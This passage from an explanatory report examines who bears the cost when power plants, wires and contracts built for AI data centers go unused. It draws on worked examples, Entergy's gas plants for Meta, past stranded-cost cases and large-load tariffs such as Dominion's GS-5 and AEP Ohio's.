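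A legal limit on training the most advanced AI systems would probably not excuse a tech company from its power contract. Even a ban on new data centers would be a doubtful excuse, because the power goes to the grid and the company could still take delivery and resell it. A financial contract involves no delivery of power, so the ban would be irrelevant.

Reselling the power in a slump would be expensive because the market price would probably be falling too. In the 835 MW example, a fall in the market price from $50 to $30 per MWh raises the buyer's yearly cost from $329 million to $461 million.

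The largest technology companies could afford $461 million, which is less than 1% of the roughly $80 billion Microsoft planned to spend on AI data centers in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. A smaller company that depends on investors could fail in the same slump that made its contract a burden. The plant's owner would then have any credit support it had obtained, a claim in bankruptcy and a reactor selling power at market prices.

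Even a rich buyer might try to renegotiate. With ten years left and a market price of $30, the remaining payments in the example are worth about $3.2 billion. The buyer could offer $2.5 billion to end the contract, and the owner might accept that to avoid years in court or to keep a customer it hopes to sell to again. The owner would be more willing if it had another buyer waiting, which is less likely when demand for computing has fallen everywhere. If work on an uprate hasn't started, canceling it could save both sides money because the owner would not have to buy the new equipment.

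Technology companies have dropped several large projects since the start of 2025, but none of the known cases involved a signed long-term contract for a reactor's output. TD Cowen's analysts said in March 2025 that Microsoft had dropped about 2 GW of data center projects in the US and Europe (Bank Automation News, *Microsoft abandons data center projects, TD Cowen says*). The research firm SemiAnalysis said these were non-binding letters of intent and considered it more important that Microsoft froze 1.5 GW of data centers it was developing itself (summarized in The Decoder, *Microsoft downshifts on data centers*). In October 2026, Microsoft reportedly left an agreement for a data center in Essex, England, where grid officials did not expect to supply power until the 2030s (Hindustan Times, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale data center deal in UK*).

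OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand their campus in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW after they failed to agree on financing and OpenAI's forecasts of its needs changed. The site's developer then looked for another tenant, and the chipmaker Nvidia paid a $150 million deposit and helped court Meta, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled*. Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity that Microsoft gave up in Europe. In both cases rivals were still expanding, but if demand fell across the industry, far fewer companies would be available to take over unwanted capacity.

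Amazon's reported agreement with Fermi is the closest case to a power contract. Fermi planned to build 11 GW of gas, nuclear and other supply for a data center campus in Texas. In December 2025 it announced that a prospective tenant had ended an agreement to put up $150 million toward construction, and its shares fell 46% that day. Business Insider identified the tenant as Amazon, according to *資料中心能源設施商Fermi提前終止合約的大租戶 據報導正是亞馬遜*, a Chinese-language report from Taiwan's United Daily News group. Fermi's chief executive said the two were still discussing a 20-year deal worth more than $20 billion. The tenant had agreed to advance money but had not yet signed the long-term contract, so it could leave at little cost.

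Most of the signed reactor contracts have barely begun, so buyers have had little chance to test them. Meta's purchases from Perry were due to start in December 2026, and those from Clinton in June 2027. Crane has to restart before it can deliver power to Microsoft.

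## Who pays if the forecast demand does not arrive?

Microsoft and Google would still owe money on their reactor contracts if they no longer wanted the power. But when a regulated utility builds a plant for a data center, it adds the cost to its rate base. The cost stays there if the data center leaves, so the utility can ask its remaining customers to pay it.

### The $1 billion plant without its data center

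Suppose a utility builds the $1 billion plant from the earlier example, with a 40-year life and a 7.5% return, to serve one data center whose payments cover the plant's charges. The utility would still have $875 million of the plant's cost left to depreciate if the data center left after five years, and $625 million if it left at the end of a 15-year contract.

| | Leaves after 5 years | Leaves after 15 years |
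|---|---|---|
| Undepreciated cost | $875 million | $625 million |
| Return in the next year | $65.6 million | $46.9 million |
| Depreciation in the next year | $25 million | $25 million |
| Total charge in the next year | $90.6 million | $71.9 million |
| Total charges until year 40 | $2.06 billion | $1.23 billion |

These figures leave out staff, maintenance and taxes. The total charges exceed the undepreciated cost because they include decades of return. Discounted at the same 7.5%, they are worth exactly $875 million or $625 million on the day the data center leaves.

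Other customers don't pay for the shortfall until the commission sets new rates. Until then, the utility loses the data center's payments, and a year's delay costs its shareholders about $91 million in the five-year case. When the utility files a rate case, its revenue requirement still includes the plant, but it has fewer megawatt-hours over which to spread the cost. If the remaining customers buy 20 million MWh a year and all pay the same rate, the plant adds $4.53 per MWh, or about $3.76 a month for an average household.

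### Selling the power or refusing the cost

The utility can reduce the charge by selling the plant's output. At recent gas plant prices, $1 billion buys roughly 400 MW. The table shows two illustrative markets for a 400 MW plant that runs 60% of the time. The energy margin is what the plant earns per MWh after fuel and operating costs.

| | Tight market | Slump |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity price per MW per day | $300 | $50 |
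| Capacity revenue per year | $43.8 million | $7.3 million |
| Energy margin per MWh | $10 | $5 |
| Energy margin per year | $21.0 million | $10.5 million |
| Charge left for other customers | $25.8 million | $72.8 million |

Resale covers most of the loss if one data center fails while the rest of the industry is growing. It will cover much less if AI demand falls everywhere, because many utilities will have surplus plants at the same time.

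The utility may also need the plant for something else, such as meeting growth in other demand or replacing an old plant that retires. If it would have had to build 400 MW two years later anyway, customers have lost only the two extra years of charges, about $179 million.

A commission can also refuse to let the utility recover the cost. If it refuses everything, shareholders lose the $875 million, minus whatever the plant earns. It could instead let the utility collect the $25 million of depreciation each year but no return. Customers would then repay the full $875 million over 35 years, but those payments are worth only about $307 million today, so the company would bear about 65% of the loss.

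A commission would struggle to justify refusing to let a utility recover its costs from customers if the utility had a signed contract, because a contract with one of the world's richest companies is good evidence that the spending was prudent. It has more room to refuse under the "used and useful" test, if its state applies that test strictly.

Utilities also argue that refusals hurt customers in the long run, because investors who fear them will demand a higher return on all the money they put into the utility. For a utility with a $20 billion rate base, half of it financed by shareholders, an extra half a percentage point of return on equity would cost customers $50 million a year. A permanent increase would cost more than the refusal had saved. However, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that allowed returns are already above what investors seem to require, so commissions probably have some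 room to refuse costs without raising returns.

### Why wires are harder to resell

Unlike a power plant, which can sell to any buyer the grid can reach, a substation and the line to it can serve only the customers connected to them. If their only customer leaves, the utility has no one else to serve with them. Utility Dive quoted Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise, a nonprofit, on the hundreds of megawatts of connections that unbuilt data centers would leave unused: "we don't really have anything else that could take up that space."

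Another data center might take over an unused site, though probably not after an industry-wide slump. A long high-voltage line that relieves congestion keeps its value because it is useful to everyone on the network.

Overbuilding wires costs less per gigawatt than overbuilding power plants, though. FirstEnergy estimated that each gigawatt of new demand would require about $250 million of transmission, while Entergy's latest gas plants cost about $2.4 billion per gigawatt. A utility that builds only wires therefore risks less money on each customer, but it would recover a smaller share of that money if the demand did not arrive.

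### Entergy's gas plants for Meta

Entergy Louisiana is building gas plants to power two adjacent Meta data centers in Richland Parish, a poor rural area in northeastern Louisiana. In August 2025, the Louisiana Public Service Commission approved three plants with a combined 2,262 MW, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). The vote was 4–1. Meta agreed to pay all of the plants' costs for 15 years, but not all of the cost of a transmission line, according to WWNO's *Entergy’s plan to power new Meta data center gets regulatory approval* (2025). Larry Hand, an Entergy vice president, expected the net effect on a customer's monthly bill to be "plus or minus a dollar or so." He said the plants would replace aging ones if Meta did not renew its agreement in 2041.

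In March 2026, Entergy applied to build seven more units at a cost of $12.9 billion under a 20-year contract with a Meta subsidiary. These details come from Burgess (2026), a utility consultant who testified for two opponents of the plan, the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists.

| Units | Capacity | Cost | Planned start | Depreciation period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
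| Richland 1 and 2 | 1,508 MW | $3.5 billion | March 2030 | 20 years |
| Richland 3 and 4 | 1,508 MW | $3.6 billion | October 2030 | 20 years |
| Pointe Coupee 1 to 3 | 2,262 MW | $5.8 billion | December 2030 to June 2031 | 32 years |

Entergy would also build about $1.5 billion of transmission and at least $700 million of batteries. WWNO's *Entergy wants to fast-track $21B Meta deal* (2026) put the whole application at $21.37 billion, while Burgess counted about $15.8 billion. Most of the difference is probably equipment that Meta would pay for directly, including a 90-mile high-voltage line, 20 to 30 miles of local lines and nine switching stations. Because Meta pays for these in advance, they never enter the rate base, so the contract protects other customers from the cost of much of the equipment that would be hardest to resell.

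### After Meta's contract ends

Entergy says Meta's minimum payments should cover the plants' full fixed costs while the contract lasts. S&P Global reported that the company says Meta is covering all of its incremental costs. The disagreement is mainly about what happens when Meta stops paying.

The contract ends in 2048, but the Pointe Coupee units won't be paid off until the 2060s. If their value falls by the same amount each year from their planned start dates, about $2.6 billion of the $5.8 billion will remain. At a 7.5% return, customers would owe about $375 million for them in the following year. Some of the cost of the Richland units may remain too, since depreciating them over 20 years from 2030 would take until 2050.

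A consultant testifying for the Sierra Club warned in October 2026 that existing customers could have to pay the plants' costs after Meta's contract ends. Entergy says its agreements protect existing customers from additional costs, according to Biz New Orleans' *Entergy Reports 35% Increase in Quarterly Earnings*. The depreciation schedule supports the consultant's warning, because the protections Entergy describes mostly apply while Meta is a customer. But the $2.6 billion not yet depreciated when the contract ends would be a loss only to the extent that the plants were then worth less than that.

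Entergy's argument about replacing old plants is stronger for the first three units than for the seven new ones. Commissioner Davante Lewis, who cast the only vote against the first deal, said aging plants had provided a natural hedge in that deal but "we don't have that type of offset" in the new one, WWNO reported. The approved and proposed units total about 7,500 MW, and for the argument to hold, Entergy would have to need most of that for other customers in 2048. Logan Burke of the Alliance for Affordable Energy pointed out that Louisiana's population is falling, so there may be fewer people to share the cost.

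Burgess proposed that if Meta does not renew, customers should pay for at most $2 billion of the remaining value, and only if the commission finds the plants used and useful. Entergy's shareholders would pay the rest. That would give Entergy a reason to press Meta to renew, or to look early for another buyer.

### If Meta leaves early

The contract requires Meta to pay a fee for unrecovered costs if it leaves before 2048. Burgess identified an exception that could matter more than the fee. Under it, Entergy may propose to keep some of the plants as "retained generators" on the grounds that they benefit other customers. Meta's fee would not cover those plants, and Entergy could ask to recover their cost from its other customers.

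Entergy would have a reason to use this exception because it would keep earning a return on a plant it retained, but not on one it sold or dismantled. When asked how a surplus plant would benefit customers, the company said it could sell the capacity or avoid building something else. Burgess objected that by this reasoning any surplus is a benefit, whatever it costs. The contract seems to give the commission some say in the decision but sets no test for the commission to apply. Burgess recommended barring Entergy from charging other customers for a retained plant until 2048, unless it finds another large customer to pay.

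Some exception of this kind is sensible, because customers gain by keeping a plant that is worth more to them than its remaining cost. But Entergy would make the case for keeping the plant after Meta had left, when a surplus plant would probably be worth much less than one is now.

Meta's ability to pay is a smaller concern, because it has revenue of about $215 billion a year and guarantees its subsidiary's payments. Entergy also requires default insurance, but Burgess reported that the first policy would probably last three to five years and that insurers would not sell enough to cover the whole exposure. The testimony recommends collateral worth at least half of the plants' remaining value. Meta sold 80% of the first data center's site to the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, and the commission declined to investigate what that meant for customers, according to Earthjustice's *Consumer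 Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe*. Earthjustice, whose lawyers represent the two groups, sees the sale as a way for Meta to avoid the project's financial risk.

### How large is the promised benefit?

In March 2026, Entergy Louisiana and Meta announced customer savings of $2.65 billion, according to Shreveport-Bossier Journal's *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement* (2026). In its filings with the commission, Entergy estimated a net benefit to other customers of $1.97 billion in 2026 dollars if Meta renews, and $991 million if it doesn't.

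These benefits are small differences between large numbers. Entergy's model includes about $28.5 billion in costs, and Burgess calculated that a 3.5% increase in costs would eliminate the benefit if Meta does not renew. Entergy said it had not tested what would happen if Meta used less power than expected. The model also values surplus capacity at the cost of a new gas turbine, even though a surplus could sell for very little if data center demand fell across the region.

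Costs on the first three plants have risen by more than 3.5%. By May 2026, the projected cost of the plants and their transmission was $465 million, or 11.7%, over the original estimate. Hawkins (2026) reported in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* that one of the plants was still over its original budget in November. Entergy has allowed about 5% for contingencies on the seven new units, and its estimates for five of them are still preliminary.

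Meta would pay most of any cost overrun as long as it remained a customer, because Entergy would adjust Meta's minimum payments to match the actual costs. Burgess accepted this but noted that the final adjustment would not come until about 2035, and that a more expensive plant would also leave a larger balance after the contract ends. The claim that a 3.5% overrun would leave customers worse off is therefore too strong if Meta remains a customer and makes its payments, but more reasonable if Meta leaves or uses much less gas-fired power than planned.

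Entergy also has to reserve gas pipeline space for the new plants whether or not they run, and it plans to recover the fixed charges for that space through the fuel rate that all customers pay. If Meta used less electricity, its share of these charges would fall and other customers' shares would rise.

Meta's growth can also affect bills through plants that are not in its contract. Entergy planned to spend $1.8 billion on Cottonwood, an existing 1,260 MW gas plant in Texas, and said the purchase was for demand unrelated to data centers. According to testimony prepared for the commission, the need came mainly from Meta. The purchase would have raised the average household's bill by about $9 a month, and Entergy dropped it, according to Straight Arrow News' *Louisiana utility’s plan to buy Texas power plant derailed over ratepayer cost*. A consultant had earlier estimated the increase at $8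 or more, according to Axios' *Report questions Entergy's Meta rate promise* (2026). Entergy says it will try again on terms that reduce the initial effect on bills.

### The settlement and the December vote

Entergy has settled its disputes with the commission's staff, who review the application separately from the elected commissioners. The commissioners still have to approve the project and plan to vote on December 16, 2026.

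The Sierra Club and Walmart joined the staff in backing the 2025 settlement on the first three plants, according to The Center Square, but this time the Sierra Club's witness has criticized the deal. In early December, Cathy Kunkel of the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis also warned that the expansion could raise costs and expose customers to more financial risk (White 2026, *Report warns Meta’s power build-out could drive up Entergy customers’ bills*).

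Opponents also object to the procedure. Entergy applied under the Lightning Initiative, a fast-track process the commission adopted in December 2025. It allows the commission to waive competitive bidding if the customer signs a contract for at least 15 years and its payments cover at least half of the new capacity's fixed costs during that contract. Entergy did not seek bids from other companies. Competitive bidding might have produced a cheaper or smaller set of plants, and so a smaller balance in 2048.

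In August 2026, the commission voted 3–1 to overrule an administrative law judge and let Meta withhold information about its power demand, expected jobs and economic effects, according to WWNO's *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (2026). Meta argued that the information was irrelevant and could reveal business secrets. The demand figures matter to other customers because the size of all seven units depends on those figures.

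Several groups have asked a court to stop the Louisiana Public Service Commission's vote, arguing that the commission adopted the fast-track process without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*). If the vote goes ahead and the commission finds the investment prudent, a later commission will find it much harder to refuse the cost.

### Who paid for earlier mistakes

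Power companies have several times built for demand that didn't arrive. Customers usually paid a large part of the cost, although their share varied with the law and the form of ownership.

In the 1970s, planners in the Pacific Northwest expected electricity demand to keep doubling about every ten years. The Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency of the state's publicly owned utilities, set out to build five reactors. Demand growth slowed, the estimated cost rose from about $4 billion to about $24 billion, and the agency finished only one reactor.

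Eighty-eight utilities had signed contracts to pay for two of the reactors whether or not they ran. The agency canceled both reactors in 1982. The next year the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's cities and utility districts had lacked the legal authority to sign the contracts. The agency then defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, the largest municipal default in US history at the time, and bondholders recovered only part of their money. The federal Bonneville Power Administration had backed the debt for two other reactors, and its customers across the region paid through their rates for decades.

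In the 1990s, states that restructured their power markets expected competition to lower prices, which would leave utilities unable to recover the remaining cost of many older plants, especially reactors. Estimates of the total shortfall ran to more than $100 billion. Most of these states let utilities recover much of it through a surcharge that customers had to pay even if they switched suppliers. PECO, the utility in Philadelphia, won the right to collect $5.26 billion over 12 years.

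Some of those plants later became very profitable. PECO's reactors at Limerick and Peach Bottom now belong to Constellation, which profits from current demand for nuclear power. The owners kept this gain even though customers had paid for the loss expected earlier. A commission that makes customers pay for a stranded plant could require the utility to share any profit with them if the plant's value recovers.

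In South Carolina, the private utility SCE&G and the state-owned utility Santee Cooper spent about $9 billion on two reactors at the V.C. Summer plant and abandoned them in July 2017, four months after their main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt. A 2007 state law let SCE&G charge customers for the reactors during construction, and the company raised rates nine times. Customers had paid about $2 billion by the time the project stopped.

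Dominion bought SCE&G's parent company in 2019. The deal cut bills but still let the utility collect another $2.3 billion from customers over 20 years. Shareholders also lost heavily. Santee Cooper had no shareholders, so its customers were responsible for its share of the debt, less what it recovered from Westinghouse's parent company and in legal settlements.

Investors in merchant generators, rather than customers, bear the risk of overbuilding. These companies built far too many gas plants around 2000, and several of the largest, including Mirant, NRG and Calpine, went bankrupt between 2003 and 2005. Their shareholders and lenders took the losses, and customers got cheap power from the surplus.

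These cases are better evidence of who pays for a loss than of how likely one is. V.C. Summer failed mainly because of construction problems, and gas plants are much easier to build than reactors. Washington's small public utilities had far fewer resources than Meta, but their case shows that a contract to pay regardless of use can fail for reasons unrelated to the customer's wealth.

The pattern also suggests that cooperatives and publicly owned utilities have the least protection, since they have no shareholders to absorb part of a loss. Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative expects data centers to account for more than 95% of its sales by 2032, according to Utility Dive. If most of those data centers left, the remaining members could not cover the cost of equipment built for a system that large. The cooperative does not own power plants, so its risk is mostly limited to wires and power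 contracts.

### Do data centers already raise bills?

Stranded costs are about data centers that leave or never open. Studies appear to disagree on a separate question, whether the data centers already running have raised other people's bills.

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimated how much data centers added to capacity costs by recalculating auction results without demand from existing and forecast data centers. It estimated that data centers accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total in the auction for the year starting June 2025. Over three auctions, covering June 2025 to May 2028, they accounted for $23.1 billion, or 49% of the total. Federal rules require the monitor to be independent, and market participants fund it through fees.

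Beer and colleagues, from the consulting firm E3, reviewed 11 quantitative studies and found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers in the past. Some found that data centers pay more than it costs to serve them. E3's own study of Amazon sites in four utility territories found an average surplus of $3.4 million per site. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, paid for the review and read it before publication.

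Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory funded by the US Department of Energy, found that growth in electricity demand from 2019 through 2024 tended to lower states' average rates. Beer and colleagues note that the PJM region was an exception.

The E3 review's funding is a reason to read it carefully, but it doesn't explain the disagreement. Berkeley Lab has no stake in data centers, and its general finding is close to E3's. In PJM, E3 attributes about half of the first large price increase to load growth, mostly from data centers, and the rest to changes in market rules, plant retirements and other factors. The share E3 attributes to load growth is smaller than the monitor's estimate but still amounts to billions of dollars.

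The studies can all be right because they measure different things. Berkeley Lab measured average rates, which can fall when new customers share existing costs. Suppose a utility has yearly costs of $1 billion and sells 20 million MWh a year, so its average rate is $50 per MWh. A data center buys another 2 million MWh a year. If serving it adds $60 million to yearly costs, the average rate falls to about $48. If serving it adds $200 million because the utility has no spare capacity and has to build more, the average rate rises to about $55.

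Berkeley Lab's finding that demand growth lowered rates from 2019 through 2024 is a poor guide to what happens when utilities have to build a new plant for each large customer. Many utilities still had spare capacity in those years, and PJM's price increases did not reach customers until June 2025, after the data ended.

Past savings do not protect against stranded costs. In the same example, if the data center leaves after the utility has spent the money, the $200 million a year in new costs remains and the average rate rises to $60.

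E3's finding of no subsidy is also compatible with the monitor's $23.1 billion. A customer is subsidized when it pays less than the cost of serving it, but a new customer can pay its full share and still raise the market price for everyone. Suppose a region needs 100,000 MW of capacity at $50 per MW per day, and 3,000 MW of new data centers push the price to $300. The data centers pay about $329 million a year, the same price per megawatt as everyone else. Existing customers pay about $9.1 billion a year more, which goes to power plant owners.

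Customers in PJM also pay higher capacity prices before anyone knows whether the forecast demand is real. If the data centers open late or not at all, customers have still paid the higher price for that year, even where utilities build no plants. PJM can sell surplus capacity back in later auctions, but usually for less than it paid.

The evidence from individual projects is also mixed. In Arkansas, Google agreed to pay Entergy $526 million toward Cypress Solar, a $1.6 billion solar and battery project that mainly serves Google's data center in West Memphis. The companies agreed to treat the money as payment for electric service, which lowers other customers' rates gradually over the life of the project. Subtracting it from the project's cost at the start would have reduced the rate base, the amount on which customers pay Entergy a return. State regulators calculated that this would have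 saved customers about $308 million in 2025 dollars, according to TXK Today's *Hickey apologizes for vote on utility law*.

Arkansas farmers have also begun paying a new charge, allowed by a 2025 state law, for power plants still under construction. One farmer told lawmakers in October 2026 that the charge had added about $25,000 over three months to the bills for her wells, grain bins and homes. Entergy says a household pays about $5.77 a month. The charge covers more than Google's project, so these amounts don't measure the effect of data centers alone.

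## Do special rates for data centers protect other customers?

Entergy and Meta negotiated the fee that Meta would owe for leaving its Louisiana contract early. Regulators in many states now set such terms in advance through a large-load tariff, a published rate for every new customer above a certain size. The tariff sets electricity prices, a minimum contract length, minimum bills, collateral requirements and exit fees.

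For about 20 years, data centers paid under the same general tariffs as factories and steel mills, according to Latitude Media's *What happens when the biggest customer on the grid can walk away?* Business customers usually signed up for one to three years, and their bills depended on metered use. When paper mills, car plants and textile factories closed from the 1970s to the 1990s, utilities were left with equipment that had served a single customer, and they often spread its cost over their other customers, according to CoBank's *The state of large load rate design*. A data center is easier to move than a paper mill because about 65% of the money going into data centers worldwide through 2030 will buy servers and storage, which the owner can truck to another site.

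### How each part works

A large customer normally pays an energy charge for each megawatt-hour and a demand charge for its highest draw in the month. The demand charge recovers much of the fixed cost of plants and wires, but under an ordinary tariff it falls when the customer draws less. A large-load tariff sets a minimum billed demand, usually a percentage of the capacity the customer has reserved. If a data center reserves 400 MW and the minimum is 80%, the utility bills it for at least 320 MW, even if it draws only 100 MW that month. This minimum covers the risk that a data center opens but uses much less power than it reserved.

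The contract length determines how many years the minimum bill lasts. The ramp schedule sets how much capacity the customer must pay for each year as its site grows to full use. PPL, a Pennsylvania utility, bills a new large customer for at least 80% of its scheduled load until it has covered the cost of the upgrades. Without a schedule, a utility could either bill for the full capacity from the first day or have little right to charge a customer that opened late.

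An exit fee covers the risk that the customer leaves before the contract ends. Many tariffs let a customer give up part of its capacity, typically about 20%, without a fee after giving notice, or transfer capacity to another customer.

Collateral covers the risk that the customer can't pay what it owes. A bank's letter of credit is strong collateral because the bank pays even if the customer is bankrupt. A parent company's guarantee works only if the parent can pay.

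The tariff may also put data centers in a separate customer class. This keeps the cost of their upgrades out of the rates of ordinary businesses, according to the E3 study *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). But a separate class gives little protection if its members leave, because commissions usually divide fixed costs according to each class's demand. Suppose data centers account for 30% of peak demand and pay 30% of $1 billion in yearly fixed costs. If half of that demand leaves, the remaining data centers account for about 18% of the smaller peak and pay $176 million. Everyone else's share rises from $700 million to $824 million, unless minimum bills or exit fees make up the difference.

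### How common the tariffs are

Beer and colleagues count at least 38 large-load tariffs that utilities established from 2018 to 2026, 30 of them in 2025 and 2026. They looked for specific protections, such as minimum demand payments, exit fees and contracts longer than ten years. DELTa, a public database that the Smart Electric Power Alliance maintains with a North Carolina university center, is broader. It listed 104 tariffs and service rules in 37 states at the end of June 2026, including proposals, according to Smart Electric Power Alliance's *what is a large load tariff*. Three months earlier it had listed 77. By September, 25 states had approved at least one large-load tariff and seven more were considering one, according to Edison Electric Institute's *Large Load Projects and Tariffs* (2026).

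The typical terms below come mostly from CoBank's analysis of DELTa, and the collateral range from Bertolacini and colleagues.

| Part | Typical terms | A stricter or more detailed example |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | about 50 MW on average | 25 MW (Dominion) |
| Contract length | 10 years or more | 20 years (Florida Power & Light) |
| Minimum bill | about 80% of reserved capacity | 90% (Kentucky Power) |
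| Ramp schedule | up to 5 years | 4 years (Dominion) |
| Collateral | 12 to 25 times the largest monthly bill or the monthly minimum | $1.5 million per MW (Dominion) |
| Exit fee | varies, often several years of minimum bills | 14 years of minimum charges (Dominion) |

Latitude Media's review of 25 tariffs in 19 states found an almost identical average minimum bill of 79%. These averages make the protection look more uniform than it is. Only 33 of the 77 filings in DELTa in March gave a minimum bill as a number, and only 44 added collateral requirements.

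### The exit fee on the $1 billion plant

Suppose a tariff fixes the yearly charge for the $1 billion plant at the first year's $100 million, with a minimum bill of 80% of that charge and an exit fee of three years' minimum bills. A data center that leaves after year 5 pays an exit fee of $240 million (3 × $80 million). The utility still has $875 million of the plant's cost to depreciate, so the fee leaves $635 million uncovered.

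| Exit fee | Payment on leaving | Left uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of bills at 80% | $240 million | $635 million |
| 3 years of bills at 100% | $300 million | $575 million |
| The remaining 10 years of a 15-year contract at 80% | $800 million | $75 million |
| The remaining 15 years of a 20-year contract at 80% | $1,200 million | none |
| The plant's undepreciated cost | $875 million | none |

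Raising the minimum bill barely helps. Extending the fee to the end of the contract closes most of the gap if the customer pays it all when it leaves. If the customer instead paid $80 million a year for ten years, the payments would be worth about $549 million on the day it left, at a 7.5% discount rate, leaving $326 million uncovered.

The simplest way to close the gap is to charge the customer the plant's undepreciated cost, minus what the plant is worth to someone else. A $1.2 billion fee would exceed the undepreciated cost, so a commission that uses a fee covering many years would sensibly cap it at that cost.

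In 2025, Maryland lawmakers considered a tariff bill with a much longer exit fee, but it died in committee. According to the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026), the bill would have required a customer to sign for 20 years after the ramp-up period, pay for at least 90% of its reserved capacity on the wires, and pay ten years of minimum charges if it left after year 10. For the $1 billion plant, that exit fee would be $900 million, compared with an undepreciated cost of $750 million.

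The utility also has to be able to collect the fee. In the example, the minimum monthly bill is $6.7 million, so typical collateral of 12 to 25 times that amount would be $80 million to $167 million. If the developer went bankrupt, the utility could be sure of collecting only a third to two-thirds of the $240 million fee.

Strict terms may drive away customers that would have helped pay for the existing grid. Latitude Media cites 56 GW of power supply that data center developers plan to build on their own sites, about three-quarters of it gas. Bertolacini and colleagues think a data center that is fully off the grid may pose the lowest risk to other customers, because the utility builds nothing for it. But it contributes nothing to the grid's fixed costs.

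### Dominion's GS-5 and AEP's Ohio tariff

Virginia's commission approved Dominion's new rate class, GS-5, in November 2025, and the class takes effect in January 2027. AEP Ohio already applies its data center tariff.

| Term | Dominion GS-5 | AEP Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 25 MW or more, with steady use | data centers above 25 MW |
| Contract | 14 years, including a 4-year ramp | 12 years, including a 4-year ramp |
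| Minimum bill | 85% for wires, 60% for generation | 85% |
| Financial backing | $1.5 million per MW, less up to 70% for customers with good credit | a financial sponsor must co-sign |
| Exit fee | minimum charges for the 14-year contract, due at once | 36 months of minimum charges |

The weakest protection in GS-5 is probably its 60% minimum charge for generation, since power plants usually cost far more per gigawatt than wires. A data center that stayed in Virginia but used half of its reserved capacity would pay only $60 million of the $100 million first-year charge on the example plant. With 36 months' notice, a customer can also reduce its reserved capacity by 20% without a fee, or by 50% if it finds a replacement.

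Bertolacini and colleagues tested GS-5 on a hypothetical 100 MW data center. CloudHQ, a data center developer, paid for the study and reviewed it before publication. In the model, Dominion has no spare capacity, buys 60% of the power from the PJM market and builds solar, wind, gas and battery projects to supply the rest.

If the data center operates as planned, Dominion collects $836 million over the life of the project and spends $799 million to serve it, both in 2025 dollars. The $37 million surplus becomes $166 million if Dominion uses cheaper sources of power, and a loss of $92 million if it uses more expensive ones. More than half of the revenue, $456 million, comes from riders that Dominion had not yet set. E3 used the riders of an existing tariff instead, and a modest error in that estimate could erase the surplus.

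The second test covers a customer that pays late or stops paying. E3 found that collateral from a customer with a good credit rating would cover most of the first year's expected revenue. The larger collateral from a customer without a good rating could exceed that revenue.

In the third test, Dominion spends $415 million on plants and transmission for a data center that never arrives. E3 calculates that the exit fee would cover $215 million and collateral $142 million, leaving other customers to pay $57 million. Under the previous tariff, they would have paid the whole $415 million. E3 estimates that the $57 million would add $0.000042 per kilowatt-hour, or about 3.5 cents a month for an average household.

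That result depends on adding the collateral to the exit fee. Collateral normally guarantees a debt, and a utility returns it once the customer has paid. If GS-5 works that way, Dominion recovers only the $215 million fee, and other customers must cover the remaining $200 million, about half of the cost. Even with E3's method, a customer that posted only 30% of the collateral because of its good credit would leave about $157 million unpaid.

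E3 reasonably calls this an extreme case, because Dominion could use the equipment to serve another customer or sell the capacity in PJM. But a shortfall of $200 million per 100 MW would total $10 billion if the data centers that failed to arrive added up to 5,000 MW, less than half of what northern Virginia already has connected. Spread the same way as E3's estimate, that would cost an average household about $6 a month, and Dominion would be trying to resell the capacity during a slump.

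AEP Ohio's tariff mainly protects other customers from the cost of unused wires, because AEP Ohio does not own regulated power plants. A data center that cancels its project or delays it by more than 12 months must pay all of the construction costs, according to Latitude Media's *the unsettled landscape of large load tariffs*. The tariff also charges $10,000 to $100,000 for the initial study, depending on the size of the request, and lets AEP Ohio suspend service to a customer that materially exceeds its reserved capacity. NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *DELTa Tariff Characteristics and Trends Across the US* (2026) describes some of these terms and adds that a financial sponsor must sign the agreement alongside the customer, which makes it harder for a wealthy company to avoid the bill by signing through a subsidiary with few assets.

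The exit fee offers more protection than its 36 months suggest, because a customer can leave only after five years and with three years' notice. If it gives notice at the end of year 5, it leaves after year 8 and then pays for three more years, so it has paid for 11 of the contract's 12 years. If it can give notice earlier and leave at the end of year 5, it pays for only eight.

AEP Ohio halved its large-load forecast after regulators approved the tariff, according to Energy Central's *Large load tariffs proliferate as states take more active role*. This is the clearest effect of any tariff so far, and it matters because a utility has no reason to build for a doubtful project it has dropped from its forecast. Experts told Utility Dive that it was too soon to know whether exit fees and collateral will raise the money they are supposed to, and most of the contracts are only a year or two old.

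### What the tariffs leave out

The tariffs share the main weakness of Entergy's contract with Meta, which ends before all the plants are paid off. A utility that depreciates a plant evenly over 40 years recovers only 35% of its cost during a 14-year contract and 30% during a 12-year one.

The utility can avoid this by depreciating the plant over the contract instead of over its working life. For the $1 billion plant and a 15-year contract, depreciation rises from $25 million to $67 million a year, and the first-year charge from $100 million to $142 million. The data center would pay more, but the plant would be paid off by the end of the contract, and other customers could then use it. Entergy roughly follows this approach for four of its gas units for Meta, which it depreciates over 20 years, but not for the other three, which it depreciates over 32.

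Collateral is weakest for the developers that pose the most risk to other customers. Many developers build data centers to rent to technology companies and have little money of their own. If a developer loses its tenant, its letter of credit may be all that the utility can collect. Michigan's commission therefore required one utility, Consumers Energy, to collect collateral equal to half of a large customer's exit fee, which leaves the other half unsecured. The required collateral shrinks over the course of the contract.

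Collateral discounts for customers with good credit are also risky, because a company with a strong rating today may not keep it for 14 years. A slump in AI could lower the ratings of several large customers at once, leaving the utility with too little collateral from each. A tariff can require a customer to post more when its rating falls, but the company may be short of cash by then.

### The Harvard critique

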